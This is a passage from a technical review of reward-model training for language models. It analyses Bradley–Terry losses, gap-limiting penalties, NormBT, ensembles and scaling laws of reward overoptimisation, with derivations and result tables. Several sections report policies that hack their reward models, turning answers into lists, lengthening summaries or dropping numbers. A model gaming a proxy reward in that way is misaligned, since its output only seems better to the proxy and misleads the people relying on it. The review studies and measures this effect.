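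Hong and colleagues attribute the fall to unfamiliar response styles and recommend that developers collect preference data from many different language models. The new responses may also have been harder to rank, and the fall in τ doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The original pool ranged from GPT-4 to much weaker models such as Alpaca-7B, while the four newer models were all small and trained to follow instructions, so their responses may have been closer in quality.

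They call it "over-optimisation" when accuracy rises on familiar data but stagnates or falls on unfamiliar data. These tests don't optimise a policy, so the pattern is closer to overfitting.

### Testing the explanation with other losses

If growing scores caused the failure, then losses that restrain growth should help and losses that encourage it should do harm. Hong and colleagues compared the ordinary logistic loss with four alternatives:

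- The hinge loss stops widening a gap once it reaches a fixed size.
- A normalised loss replaces the gap d with d / √(r_w² + r_l²), so that doubling both scores leaves the loss unchanged.
- A margin-boosting loss adds two terms to the logistic loss, −log σ(r_w) and −log σ(−r_l), which push the preferred score up and the rejected score down separately.
- Their own proposal, batch sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty that keeps the average score in each batch near zero.

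The table gives τ on the hardest test, in which both the prompts and the response models were new.

| Loss | Llama 1B | Qwen 1.5B | Llama 3B | Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.507 | 0.557 | 0.609 | 0.587 |
| Hinge | 0.513 | 0.556 | 0.610 | 0.569 |
| Normalised | 0.449 | 0.451 | 0.551 | 0.528 |
| Margin-boosting | 0.494 | 0.520 | 0.585 | 0.556 |
| Logistic with batch penalty | 0.521 | 0.557 | 0.631 | 0.611 |

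The margin-boosting loss did worse than the logistic loss for every base model on all four tests, as the explanation predicts. But it also gives the scores a fixed zero point, pushing every preferred response above zero and every rejected one below, whatever the prompt. A response that beat a weak rival may be worse than one that lost to a strong rival, so this zero point can conflict with the correct ranking.

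The normalised loss removes the incentive to increase the overall scale, yet it gave the worst results. Hong and colleagues conclude that the size of the hidden states carries information the reward model needs, and that a weaker constraint works better. But the normalised loss has other peculiarities. It depends on the level of the scores, so a pair scoring 2 and 1 gets a normalised gap of 0.45, while a pair scoring 12 and 11 gets 0.06. The normalised gap also can't exceed √2, which limits the predicted probability to about 80%.

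Comparing the hinge loss with the logistic loss is the most direct test of whether wide reward gaps do harm, because the hinge loss limits the gap and changes little else. The hinge loss did slightly better for two base models and worse for the other two.

The batch penalty gave the best results, although its advantage for the 1.5-billion-parameter model was less than 0.001. It only slightly reduced the reward models' sensitivity to new response models. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, τ fell by 0.110 between the second and fourth tests with the penalty, compared with 0.118 without it. Most of the gain also appeared on familiar response models.

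### What the batch penalty can and cannot limit

For a batch of B pairs, there are 2B scores. Let m be their average. The penalty that Hong and colleagues define is

λm²,

where λ sets its strength. They say it prevents scores from growing too large in either direction, and they support this with a formula for its gradient. In that formula, the penalty pulls each score r towards zero with a force proportional to r itself.

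This gradient doesn't follow from the penalty. Since m is the sum of all the scores divided by 2B, the derivative of m² with respect to any one score is

2m × 1/(2B) = m/B.

The penalty's gradient is the same for every response in the batch, regardless of that response's score. The printed gradient, r/B, corresponds to a different penalty, the average of the squared scores.

The penalty as defined can't cap the reward gap, because it squares the average score instead of averaging the squared scores. Suppose every preferred response in a batch scores 5 and every rejected one scores −5. The average score is zero, so its square is also zero, while the average of the squared scores is 25. If training then raises every preferred score by 1 and lowers every rejected score by 1, all the gaps widen by 2 and the squared average is still zero. On separable data, the total loss therefore still has no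 finite minimum as long as the model can keep its scores centred.

A penalty on the average of the squares would cap it. For one pair with scores d/2 and −d/2, this penalty adds λd²/4 to the loss, and setting the derivative of the total to zero gives

d(1 + e^d) = 2/λ.

This has the same form as the equation for weight decay. At the three strengths the study tried, the largest gaps would be 7.8 (λ = 0.0001), 5.8 (λ = 0.001) and 3.9 (λ = 0.01).

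Penalising the squared batch average, m², centres the scores and also discourages differences between prompts in the general level of scores. Because each batch is a random sample, the expected value of m² is the square of the overall average plus the variance of the pair averages, (r_w + r_l)/2, divided by B. With B = 128, the effect on differences between prompts is weak. The pairwise logistic loss does not constrain the score level of each prompt.

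Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a widely used training library, describes a related penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues proposed in 2023. The penalty squares the sum of the two scores in each pair, (r_w + r_l)², so it controls the level for each prompt much more strongly. The library leaves it off by default. It can't limit the gap either, since the sum stays the same when one score rises by as much as the other falls.

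### Results of the penalty at a larger scale

Hong and colleagues also trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on a curated set of 80,000 pairs from the AI developer Skywork. For the comparison without a penalty, they used the reward model that Skywork had released. They tested the models on RM-Bench, a benchmark of response pairs that differ subtly in content and vary in style. The wrong response has the more elaborate style in the hard comparisons, and the right response does in the easy ones.

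| Penalty strength λ | Hard accuracy | Normal accuracy | Easy accuracy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

The two training recipes may differ in more than the penalty, but this seems to matter little, because the model trained with a nearly absent penalty (λ = 0.0001) reproduced the released model's results. As the penalty grew stronger, hard accuracy rose by 7.9 points, easy accuracy fell by 6.5, and overall accuracy stayed flat. The penalised models relied less on style, which helps when style favours the wrong response and hurts when it favours the right one. Hong and colleagues consider this trade worthwhile, citing the benchmark's developers, who found that hard accuracy best predicts the resulting policy's performance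 and that easy accuracy barely predicts it.

The hidden states changed as well. Their effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions they use, was 23 on the training data and 34 on RM-Bench for the released model. For the penalised model it was about 33 on both. The two models thus used similar numbers of directions on new text, but the released model compressed the training data into fewer. Hong and colleagues interpret this compression as overfitting.

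#### Effects on the policy

They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against each reward model, using λ = 0.001 for the penalised one. AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 prompts, estimates how often a judge model prefers the policy's response to a fixed reference response, after adjusting for length.

| Policy | Average length (characters) | Adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2,247 | 2.59% |
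| Trained on the released reward model | 2,180 | 8.41% |
| Trained on the penalised reward model | 1,337 | 9.02% |

The 7% increase in win rate described in the abstract is a difference of 0.61 percentage points, or about five prompts, which is too small to show that one policy is better. The change in length is much clearer. The policy reached about the same win rate with responses 39% shorter, which fits the reduced reliance on style.

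The two reward models must have favoured different lengths, because the scale of their scores does not explain the difference in length. Both runs used a KL coefficient of 0.05, but the average proxy reward rose by about 6 units with the released model and by about 2 with the penalised one, so the KL penalty was relatively stronger in the second run. A stronger KL penalty would have kept the length near its starting value of 2,247, but the policy in that run moved furthest from it.

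An earlier experiment with the smaller reward models avoids most of this problem, because the average proxy reward rose by about 2 units in both runs. The policy trained on the ordinary reward model stopped improving in gold reward during the second half of training, while the policy trained on the penalised one kept improving. This supports the claim that the penalty makes reward models more robust, but not that it does so by limiting gaps, since the penalty as defined can't limit them.

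### Equal errors, measured updates

The second research group looked at single pairs instead of whole batches. The upper bound that Xie and colleagues derive for a pair's gradient assumes that nearby hidden states respond similarly to changes in the weights. If J_w and J_l are the matrices that describe these responses in the layers below the head, the assumption is that

‖J_w − J_l‖ ≤ M‖h_w − h_l‖

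for some constant M. Combining this with the exact gradient at the head gives the bound:

‖∇L‖ ≤ σ(−d) × ‖h_w − h_l‖ × √(1 + M²‖u‖²).

The 1 under the square root comes from the head, and the other term comes from the layers below it. The bound implies that a pair with close hidden states can't have a large gradient. A pair with distant hidden states doesn't necessarily have a large gradient, since the gradient can be well below the bound.

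Xie and colleagues therefore grouped pairs with nearly the same reward gap, which holds the error weight almost constant, and compared gradient size with representation distance within each group. The gradient grew with distance in every group. They also compared the distance with the sensitivity of the reward gap to all the weights, ‖∇d‖. The correlation was 0.93 for gemma-2b-it, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it was 0.68 at the start of training and 0.93 later. Representation distance is thus a good proxy for sensitivity, but it can be much less accurate at the very start of training.

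The imbalance differs between tasks. RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, sorts its pairs into ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Reasoning pairs had the smallest average distance and the weakest gradients. Many of them contain almost identical code. In one example, two programs search for the largest prime factor of a number n by trying each candidate j. The correct program checks whether j is prime and the wrong one checks n instead, so they differ by a single letter.

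### Dividing by the distance

The remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by a weight:

w = μ / ‖h_w − h_l‖.

μ is a running average of the representation distance over recent batches. Training treats the weight as a constant, so the network can't lower the loss by changing the weight. A pair at twice the average distance counts half as much as usual, and a pair at half the average counts twice as much.

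NormBT's weighting makes the size of the gradient at the head depend only on the error weight and the running average. Gaps still grow at different rates, because a tied pair's gap would otherwise grow with the square of its distance, and the weighting cancels only one of the two factors of distance. For pairs with distances of 10 and 1, the first gap grows 10 times as fast as the second under NormBT, instead of 100 times. NormBT also doesn't limit how wide a gap can get, because a positive weight changes how fast the gap grows but not the direction.

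Xie and colleagues tested it with two base models and two datasets of 80,000 pairs each. One dataset was a random sample of Unified-Feedback, a collection of public preference datasets, and the other was the Skywork set. They trained every model for a single pass over the data.

| Base model and data | Reasoning, ordinary loss | Reasoning, NormBT | Average, ordinary loss | Average, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
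| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 75.4 | 80.7 | 72.3 | 73.6 |
| Llama 3B, Unified-Feedback | 71.7 | 76.9 | 74.7 | 77.0 |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 77.5 | 80.7 | 78.6 | 80.1 |
| Llama 3B, Skywork | 67.1 | 74.6 | 80.3 | 81.5 |

The paper prints 75.2 for the second average under the ordinary loss, but the four category scores it lists average 74.7.

NormBT improves accuracy where the explanation predicts it should. In the first row, the 5.3-point gain on reasoning accounts for the whole rise in the average, since the small changes in the other three categories cancel out. Among pairs on which the two reward models disagreed, NormBT's advantage was largest when the hidden states were close. With the Llama model and the Skywork data, accuracy fell by 2.2 points on ordinary chat and 1.1 on safety, so weakening the updates from distant pairs can reduce accuracy in some categories.

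In a check with five random seeds and half as much data, the correction for distance raised the reasoning score by 5.2 points, with a standard error of 2.1. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Under the ordinary loss, the reasoning score averaged 65.3 in this check and was 75.4 in the single run on the full 80,000 pairs. The amount of data may therefore affect reasoning accuracy more than the correction does.

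#### Which part of the remedy matters

Several variants help isolate the cause. Measuring distance by the angle between the hidden states gave an average of 71.9, slightly below that of the ordinary loss. Averaging the hidden states over all tokens before measuring the distance gave 69.7. Only the distance at the last token, which appears in the head's gradient, produced a gain. Clipping the batch gradient at 5.0 raised reasoning accuracy from 75.4 to 78.0, about half as much as NormBT did, even though clipping preserves each pair's share within a batch. Part of the benefit may therefore come from preventing occasional large steps.

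Without the running average μ, the score fell to 67.8, compared with 72.3 for the ordinary loss. Xie and colleagues attribute this to drift in the average representation distance, which shifted substantially during training on both datasets. A weight of 1/‖h_w − h_l‖ therefore changes the overall strength of the updates as training proceeds. A learning rate that had become too low may also partly explain the poor result. They trained with stochastic gradient descent, in which step size is proportional to gradient size, so if the average distance is 10, removing μ shrinks every step about tenfold.

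The choice of optimiser also limits how far the findings extend. Adam rescales its steps by the recent size of the gradients, which would remove most of the drift in overall update strength, but pairs within a batch would still contribute unequally. NormBT would probably help with Adam too, but these experiments don't test that.

Xie and colleagues do not test noisy data. They acknowledge that hidden states can be close because the responses are near-duplicates that differ little in quality. They removed pairs with identical ratings and used curated datasets, which makes such pairs rarer than they might be in other data.

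They also tested the reward models with best-of-n selection, using up to 402 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. A larger reward model, trained on the full Unified-Feedback collection, provided the gold scores. Reward models trained with NormBT selected responses with higher gold scores than models trained with the ordinary loss did, so the benefit wasn't confined to benchmark pairs.

### Label smoothing limits the gap but not the imbalance

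One of Xie and colleagues' comparisons is directly relevant to whether wide gaps themselves cause poor rankings. It involves label smoothing, which uses soft labels, as *Command A* does, but gives every pair the same target. Their target of 0.9 corresponds to a reward gap of about 2.2.

They describe smoothing as a uniform reduction in the size of the updates, which is accurate only for gaps below the target. At a gap of 4, the ordinary loss still widens the gap with a push of 0.018, while the smoothed loss narrows it with a push of 0.082. They miss this reversal because they drop an absolute value in their derivation. The reversal gives the smoothed loss a minimum at a finite gap, unlike NormBT or the squared batch average.

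| Loss (Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback) | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.4 | 72.3 |
| Label smoothing | 72.3 | 70.0 |
| NormBT | 80.7 | 73.6 |
| NormBT with label smoothing | 81.0 | 73.5 |

Smoothing alone made the Gemma model worse, especially on reasoning, but the Llama model's reasoning accuracy rose slightly, from 71.7 to 72.5. Xie and colleagues suggest that smoothing weakens updates that were already too weak for close pairs. The combined result fits this account, since adding a target gap of 2.2 made almost no difference once NormBT had corrected for distance.

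These results suggest that, over a single pass, how updates are distributed across pairs affects ranking accuracy more than the lack of a finite target does. They don't show that wide gaps are harmless to a policy, because RewardBench accuracy depends only on the order of the scores.

### Repeated passes and calibration

Both groups stopped training after one pass over the data, which took about 400 updates in one study and about 310 in the other. Gaps are necessarily finite after so few updates, and neither group tracked the raw gaps long enough to test the logarithmic growth the theory predicts.

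Verhoeven and colleagues trained for longer, running three passes over the data to study memorisation, although validation loss and accuracy were both best after the first. By the end of the third, held-out accuracy had fallen from 65% to 63% on one dataset and from 72% to 69% on the other. Loss and accuracy both got worse, unlike in Soudry and colleagues' image classifier, but as expected from Wu and colleagues' results on noisy labels.

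In the training curves, the loss dropped sharply and the average gradient size jumped each time a new pass began, when the reward model started to see pairs it had already trained on. A lower loss means that error weights have shrunk on the whole, which by itself would make gradients smaller. Gradients can still grow if the gaps have become more sensitive to the model's parameters, which would happen if the hidden states had moved further apart, or if a few large errors remain and dominate their batches, as mislabelled pairs can late in training. The curves don't show which of these happened.

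Verhoeven and colleagues measured predicted probabilities instead of raw scores, which still gives a rough idea of the gaps. A probability of 0.99, for example, corresponds to a gap of 4.6. After three passes, a dense cluster of pairs had average probabilities close to 1, whether or not the pairs had been in the training data. The training loss included a centring penalty like the one in the TRL library, but the penalty evidently didn't prevent wide gaps. Training adjusted only small added matrices containing about 2% of all parameters, which limited how much the networks could adapt.

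Calibration tests can also reveal oversized gaps. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of finished reward models on RewardBench 2. For each prompt, they converted a model's scores for four responses into probabilities that each response is best, then compared these probabilities with how often the responses were actually best. Well-calibrated models tended to be accurate. This correlation was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic responses, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions.

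This test compares confidence with a benchmark's correct answers, not with how often annotators agree. A reward model that is almost always right can have very wide gaps and still count as well calibrated, which may explain part of the correlation. Thies and colleagues tested each model only once, so their results don't show how calibration changes during training.

*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) reports a controlled experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect of the loss, though it studies language models that forecast the outcomes of actions rather than reward models. When a model with accurate forecasts was trained on comparisons with a Bradley–Terry loss, a measure of misplaced probability rose from 0.8 to 39 percentage points on situations from training and to 43 on new ones. With other losses on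 the same comparisons, it never exceeded 1.4. The model kept its ordering of situations by risk, and adjusting the threshold for action removed almost all the practical harm. That adjustment works when decisions depend only on the ordering, but training a policy with a fixed KL coefficient depends on more than the ordering.

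## Experiments with a known true reward

To measure overoptimisation, researchers need a gold reward for every response the policy generates. Collecting human judgements for all of them is too expensive, so most experiments use a large reward model instead.

### A large reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for validation. They optimised against each proxy by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. Hong and colleagues used ArmoRM to label pairs in the same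 way.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows some answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy selected as the number of samples grew.

| Samples | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
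| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score never falls as n grows. The gold score rises and falls irregularly on a single prompt, but its average over many prompts follows a smooth curve.

The last row also illustrates a limit of the design. The usual answer to the riddle is a sponge, but the gold model scores the pothole higher, so the experiment counts the change as an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design measures only how far the proxy departs from the labels, so it misses any difference between the labels and what people want. For example, the experiment can't detect a bias towards long answers if the gold model and the proxy share it.

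The labels in these experiments are also free of noise. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) put typical agreement between human annotators at 60–75%, so they repeated the design with a quarter of the labels reversed.

### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas fit the average gain in gold reward. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Then

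best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β differ between methods and between reward models, and this β is not the KL coefficient. For best-of-n, they calculated the KL divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n. They chose the formula using results up to n = 1,000 (a divergence of about 5.9), and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 (a divergence of about 10).

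Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak of each curve. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. The second formula can't hold very close to the starting policy, because its slope there is infinite, but the alternatives tested fitted worse.

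Larger reward models gave higher gold rewards. In reinforcement learning, α was the same for every size of reward model and β fell as size increased, so larger models helped mainly by making the decline later and gentler. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 pairs. Below that, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

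Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward. They therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how strongly different methods optimise.

They also considered why the gold reward falls instead of levelling off. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected gold reward would rise by

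Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

for each extra unit of proxy reward. With equal variances, half of every proxy gain would be real, so noise of this kind can't explain a fall. They attribute the decline mostly to responses unlike those in the training data, where a pattern such as "longer is better" no longer holds.

### How far preference data can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They argue that with M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the attainable gain in gold reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K).

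Their model has a large pool of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is a valid answer to a given prompt with probability p. Neither the choice of pairs to compare nor the starting policy depends on the rewards, so the starting policy earns μ on average. The trained policy can use the labels in any way, provided that its KL divergence from the starting policy is at most K. Its average gain over μ is then at most

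σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

#### The proof of the upper bound

The proof derives two bounds on the gain, one from the KL budget and one from the data. The first uses the standard inequality that, for any quantity f and distributions P and Q, the average of f under P is at most KL(P ‖ Q) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under Q.

Let P describe the trained policy and Q the starting policy, and let f = t(R − μ), where R is the gold reward of the chosen response and t is any positive number. The starting policy chooses without regard to reward, so the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. This gives

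t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2.

Dividing by t and setting t = √(2K)/σ, which makes the right-hand side as small as possible, gives gain ≤ σ√(2K).

The second bound uses the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The labels carry no information about the other responses, so their expected reward stays at μ. The gain therefore can't exceed the average of Z, where Z is the largest value of R − μ among the compared responses that are valid answers, or zero if none is positive.

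For any positive t, exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t(R − μ)) over these responses. There are at most 2pM of them on average, and each adds exp(t²σ²/2) on average, so

average of exp(tZ) ≤ (1 + 2pM) exp(t²σ²/2).

By Jensen's inequality, t times the average of Z is at most the logarithm of the left-hand side. Hence

gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2,

and the best choice of t gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). This is also roughly how far the best of 2pM normal draws lies above the mean.

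Aouad and colleagues show that, when M and K are large, a favourable dataset can achieve a gain within a factor of √2 of this upper bound. The dataset contains a comparison of every pair among about √(2M) responses, which reveals their full ranking. The same result holds with Bradley–Terry noise in the labels if responses are ranked by their share of wins.

The theorem explains why the gain stops growing, but not why it falls. In the favourable construction, the proxy score of a response is its expected gold reward given the labels, so optimising the proxy further may not raise the gold reward, but on average it can't lower it. The theorem's model also leaves out generalisation between similar texts, which a neural reward model uses to score responses it has never seen.

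#### The experiments

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They generated responses with a 4-billion-parameter policy and arranged them into 300 pairs for each of 1,000 prompts. Training used 600 to 300,000 pairs, always in a single pass. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each and recorded the highest average gold gain across values of n.

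Across ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and optimisation method, a straight line in √log M fitted these peaks closely, with R² from 0.947 to 0.992. Lines in M and √M fitted much worse, with R² of about 0.5 and 0.7–0.8 respectively.

The data barely distinguish √log M from log M. If the two curves are rescaled to meet at 600 and 300,000 pairs, they differ between those points by at most about 4% of their total rise. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, R² with clean labels was 0.992 for √log M and 0.990 for log M. With noisy labels, it was 0.951 for √log M and 0.954 for log M. Statistical tests on the clean-label results favoured √log M for the two larger proxies but found no significant difference for the smallest. The experiments therefore establish that returns diminish about logarithmically, but provide much weaker evidence for the square root.

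In the noisy runs, each label was drawn at random with the Bradley–Terry probability implied by the gold scores. This changed 33.6% of the labels, mostly on pairs with similar gold rewards. The fits became somewhat looser, but growth remained roughly logarithmic.

Larger datasets also meant longer training. Each update used 600 pairs, so the smallest dataset gave one update and the largest gave 500. Some of the improvement could therefore come from longer training instead of extra information. Gao and colleagues had tried to separate the two and found that four passes over 2,000 pairs gave the same gold reward as one pass, while a single pass over 8,000 pairs did substantially better.

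#### Setting the KL budget

The practical rule is to set the budget K at about log(pM), where p stands for how well comparisons carry over between prompts. A smaller budget leaves gains unused, and a larger one mainly gives the policy more room to exploit errors. Developers don't know p, but they don't need it to adjust a budget that already works, because ten times as many comparisons justify adding log 10, or about 2.3, to K whatever p is. For best-of-n, where K is close to log n − 1, n can therefore grow in proportion to the number of comparisons.

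This rule remains a hypothesis, because the fits describe the height of the peak, not the KL divergence where it occurs. Aouad and colleagues used the gold reward to find each peak, but developers would need new human judgements or another trusted evaluation. A budget that suits best-of-n also does not transfer to reinforcement learning, which needs more KL divergence for the same gain.

Extra data helps only modestly in any case. If p is 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by 40%.

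### Reward models that differ only by seed

Chance in training can make a single proxy depart from the gold reward. To measure this effect, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times on the same preference data, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. On held-out pairs from the same source, the models' accuracies had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point.

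The reward models differed far more in their choices. When two 3-billion-parameter models each picked the best of 64 summaries, they picked the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 26% if they didn't. Random picks would match less than 2% of the time. The test depends only on how each model ranks the summaries, so differences in the constants added to their rewards can't explain the disagreement.

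Reward models that disagree about which summary is best can still agree about a summary's quality. The model that chose the best of 64 summaries scored it 2.21 higher than an average one. Reward models from other pretraining runs scored it 1.68 higher, about three-quarters as much. During reinforcement learning, however, the models' rankings of the policy's responses became less similar, especially under a weak KL penalty.

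#### What ensembles repair

If reward models make different mistakes, combining their scores should cancel some of them. An ensemble can use the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The scores first need a common zero point for each prompt. Otherwise, the lowest score may come from whichever model has the lowest constant offset. Eisenstein and colleagues added their penalty on (r_w + r_l)² for this reason.

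The next table shows their results for a dialogue assistant trained against 220-million-parameter reward models. A larger reward model scored the final policies. Each ensemble averages five models.

| KL coefficient | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

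The three hardly differ when the penalty is strong. As it weakens, the single model's score drops first, and the score of the ensemble with different pretraining seeds drops last.

Coste and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion in a gold-reward experiment. They trained ensembles of five reward models on the same data, varying only the initial weights of the scoring head and the order of the pairs. With 44-million-parameter models and a quarter of the labels reversed, ensembles improved the final gold reward of best-of-n by about 75% over a single model. Taking the lowest score in the ensemble or penalising disagreement between its models prevented overoptimisation up to n = 12,500, while plain averaging did not. In reinforcement learning, these two methods also needed a KL penalty, but a coefficient of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably reduced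 the gold reward.

Validation loss did not predict which seeds would lead to overoptimisation. In the best-of-n runs with clean labels, the reward model with the highest validation loss did not overoptimise, while others with lower losses did.

A full ensemble may not be necessary in this setting. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one network with three scoring heads led to gold rewards similar to those from three separate reward models. Both did better than a single reward model.

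#### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also found exploits that their ensembles did not stop. When they trained the dialogue assistant against an ensemble, about half of its answers became lists, compared with only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the source. When they trained a summariser for factual accuracy instead, its summaries became short and left out numbers.

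In each case, every member of the ensemble gave a higher reward after the change. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members' scores differ on close decisions but can all be wrong in the same way on responses far from the training data.

A simple calculation shows how much this limits an ensemble. Suppose each of n reward models has an error variance of s², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error is

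s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With ρ = 0.5, five models reduce the variance by 40%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than 50%. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an ensemble approaches the best attainable gold reward at a rate of 1/√n if its members are unbiased. However, it notes that members fine-tuned from the same base model may share mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that measuring disagreement doesn't solve this, because it can't detect errors that every member makes.

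This may help explain why Coste and colleagues saw better results. Any biases their gold model shared with the proxies would not have counted as errors. Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human preferences and found signs of the same problem in their own evaluation. They detected more reward hacking with a general language model as judge than with the larger reward model, which was trained on the same preference data as the proxies.

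*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* uses disagreement between reward models to adjust the KL penalty instead of the score. It multiplies the penalty on each response by the variance σ² of that response's scores across ten reward models, which keeps the policy closer to its starting point where the models disagree. In 80 training runs with each method, the gold reward varied less between runs than with an ordinary penalty.

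The paper's formula for the optimal policy makes π(y) proportional to π₀(y) exp(r(y) / (βσ²(y))). This can't be right in general, because adding a constant to every score would change the policy but not the problem it solves. The correct solution is

π(y) = π₀(y) exp((r(y) − ν) / (βσ²(y)) − 1),

where ν makes the probabilities add up to 1. The training runs optimise the objective directly, so the mistake doesn't affect them.

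### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Direct methods such as DPO also overoptimise, even though they have no frozen proxy for the policy to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained summarisation models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters using DPO, IPO and SLiC, each at seven values of the KL coefficient. In place of a gold reward, they used the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

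As the KL divergence increased, the win rate rose and then fell under all three methods. The smallest models declined earliest. With a weak KL constraint, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models performed best within the first quarter of a single pass over the data, so repeated data can't be the cause of the decline. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also described these win rates well, although a quadratic in d, the shape they found for best-of-n, fitted about equally well.

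For DPO and SLiC, neither the training loss nor the accuracy with which the policy's implied rewards ranked pairs predicted the win rate well. Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to the loss placing too few constraints on responses missing from the data. They illustrated this with a small network that chose among three actions at each step and learned from a single preference pair. Under all three methods, the probability of both sequences in the pair fell, and sequences absent from the data gained a substantial share of the probability.

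Comparing the three methods also gives some evidence about wide gaps. IPO, which has a finite target gap, moved less far from the starting policy and overoptimised less than DPO. But SLiC behaved much like DPO, although its hinge loss also stops widening gaps at a finite size. The hinge loss may be too weak a safeguard because, unlike IPO's loss, it doesn't narrow a gap that updates from other pairs have made too wide.

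### Whether any experiment varied gap size alone

Two of these experiments in effect multiplied every reward gap by the same factor while keeping the ranking fixed. Gao and colleagues did this by varying the KL coefficient. A weaker KL penalty let the policy move further from its starting point, but the gold reward at a given distance was the same for every coefficient. This suggests that the overall scale of the scores determines how far the policy moves by the end of a run, not how good it is at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to other training settings.

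Aouad and colleagues did the same more directly. Instead of using best-of-n, they reweighted the sampled responses by exp(b × score) and varied b. The highest gold reward they reached followed the same roughly logarithmic trend as under best-of-n, which doesn't depend on the size of the gaps.

Neither experiment addresses the uneven widening of reward gaps that training produces. Gao and colleagues' test of repeated passes over the training data might have done so, but four passes lowered the validation loss only from 0.686 to 0.684. Both values are close to 0.693, the loss when the gap is zero, so these reward models had probably learned too little to produce wide gaps on new pairs.

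Aouad and colleagues' comparison of clean and noisy labels comes closer. Clean labels put no limit on the reward gaps of a proxy that can reproduce the gold ranking, while noisy labels give each gap a finite target equal to the gold gap. But noisy labels also carry less information about the ranking, so the comparison changes two things at once.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment, which raised scores to a high power, is still the closest to a test of uneven gaps alone, but it distorted the scores artificially instead of using gaps that had widened during training. A more direct test would be to save a reward model after one training pass and again after several, map the later model's scores onto the earlier model's distribution without changing their order, and train policies on both the original and the remapped scores.

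## Trials of losses and transforms that limit the gap

Developers can change the loss, the network that produces the hidden states, or the step that passes scores to the policy. Few of the methods they have tried cap the reward gap. Most change how much each pair influences training, and one of the best known is designed to widen gaps.

### Using the strength of a preference

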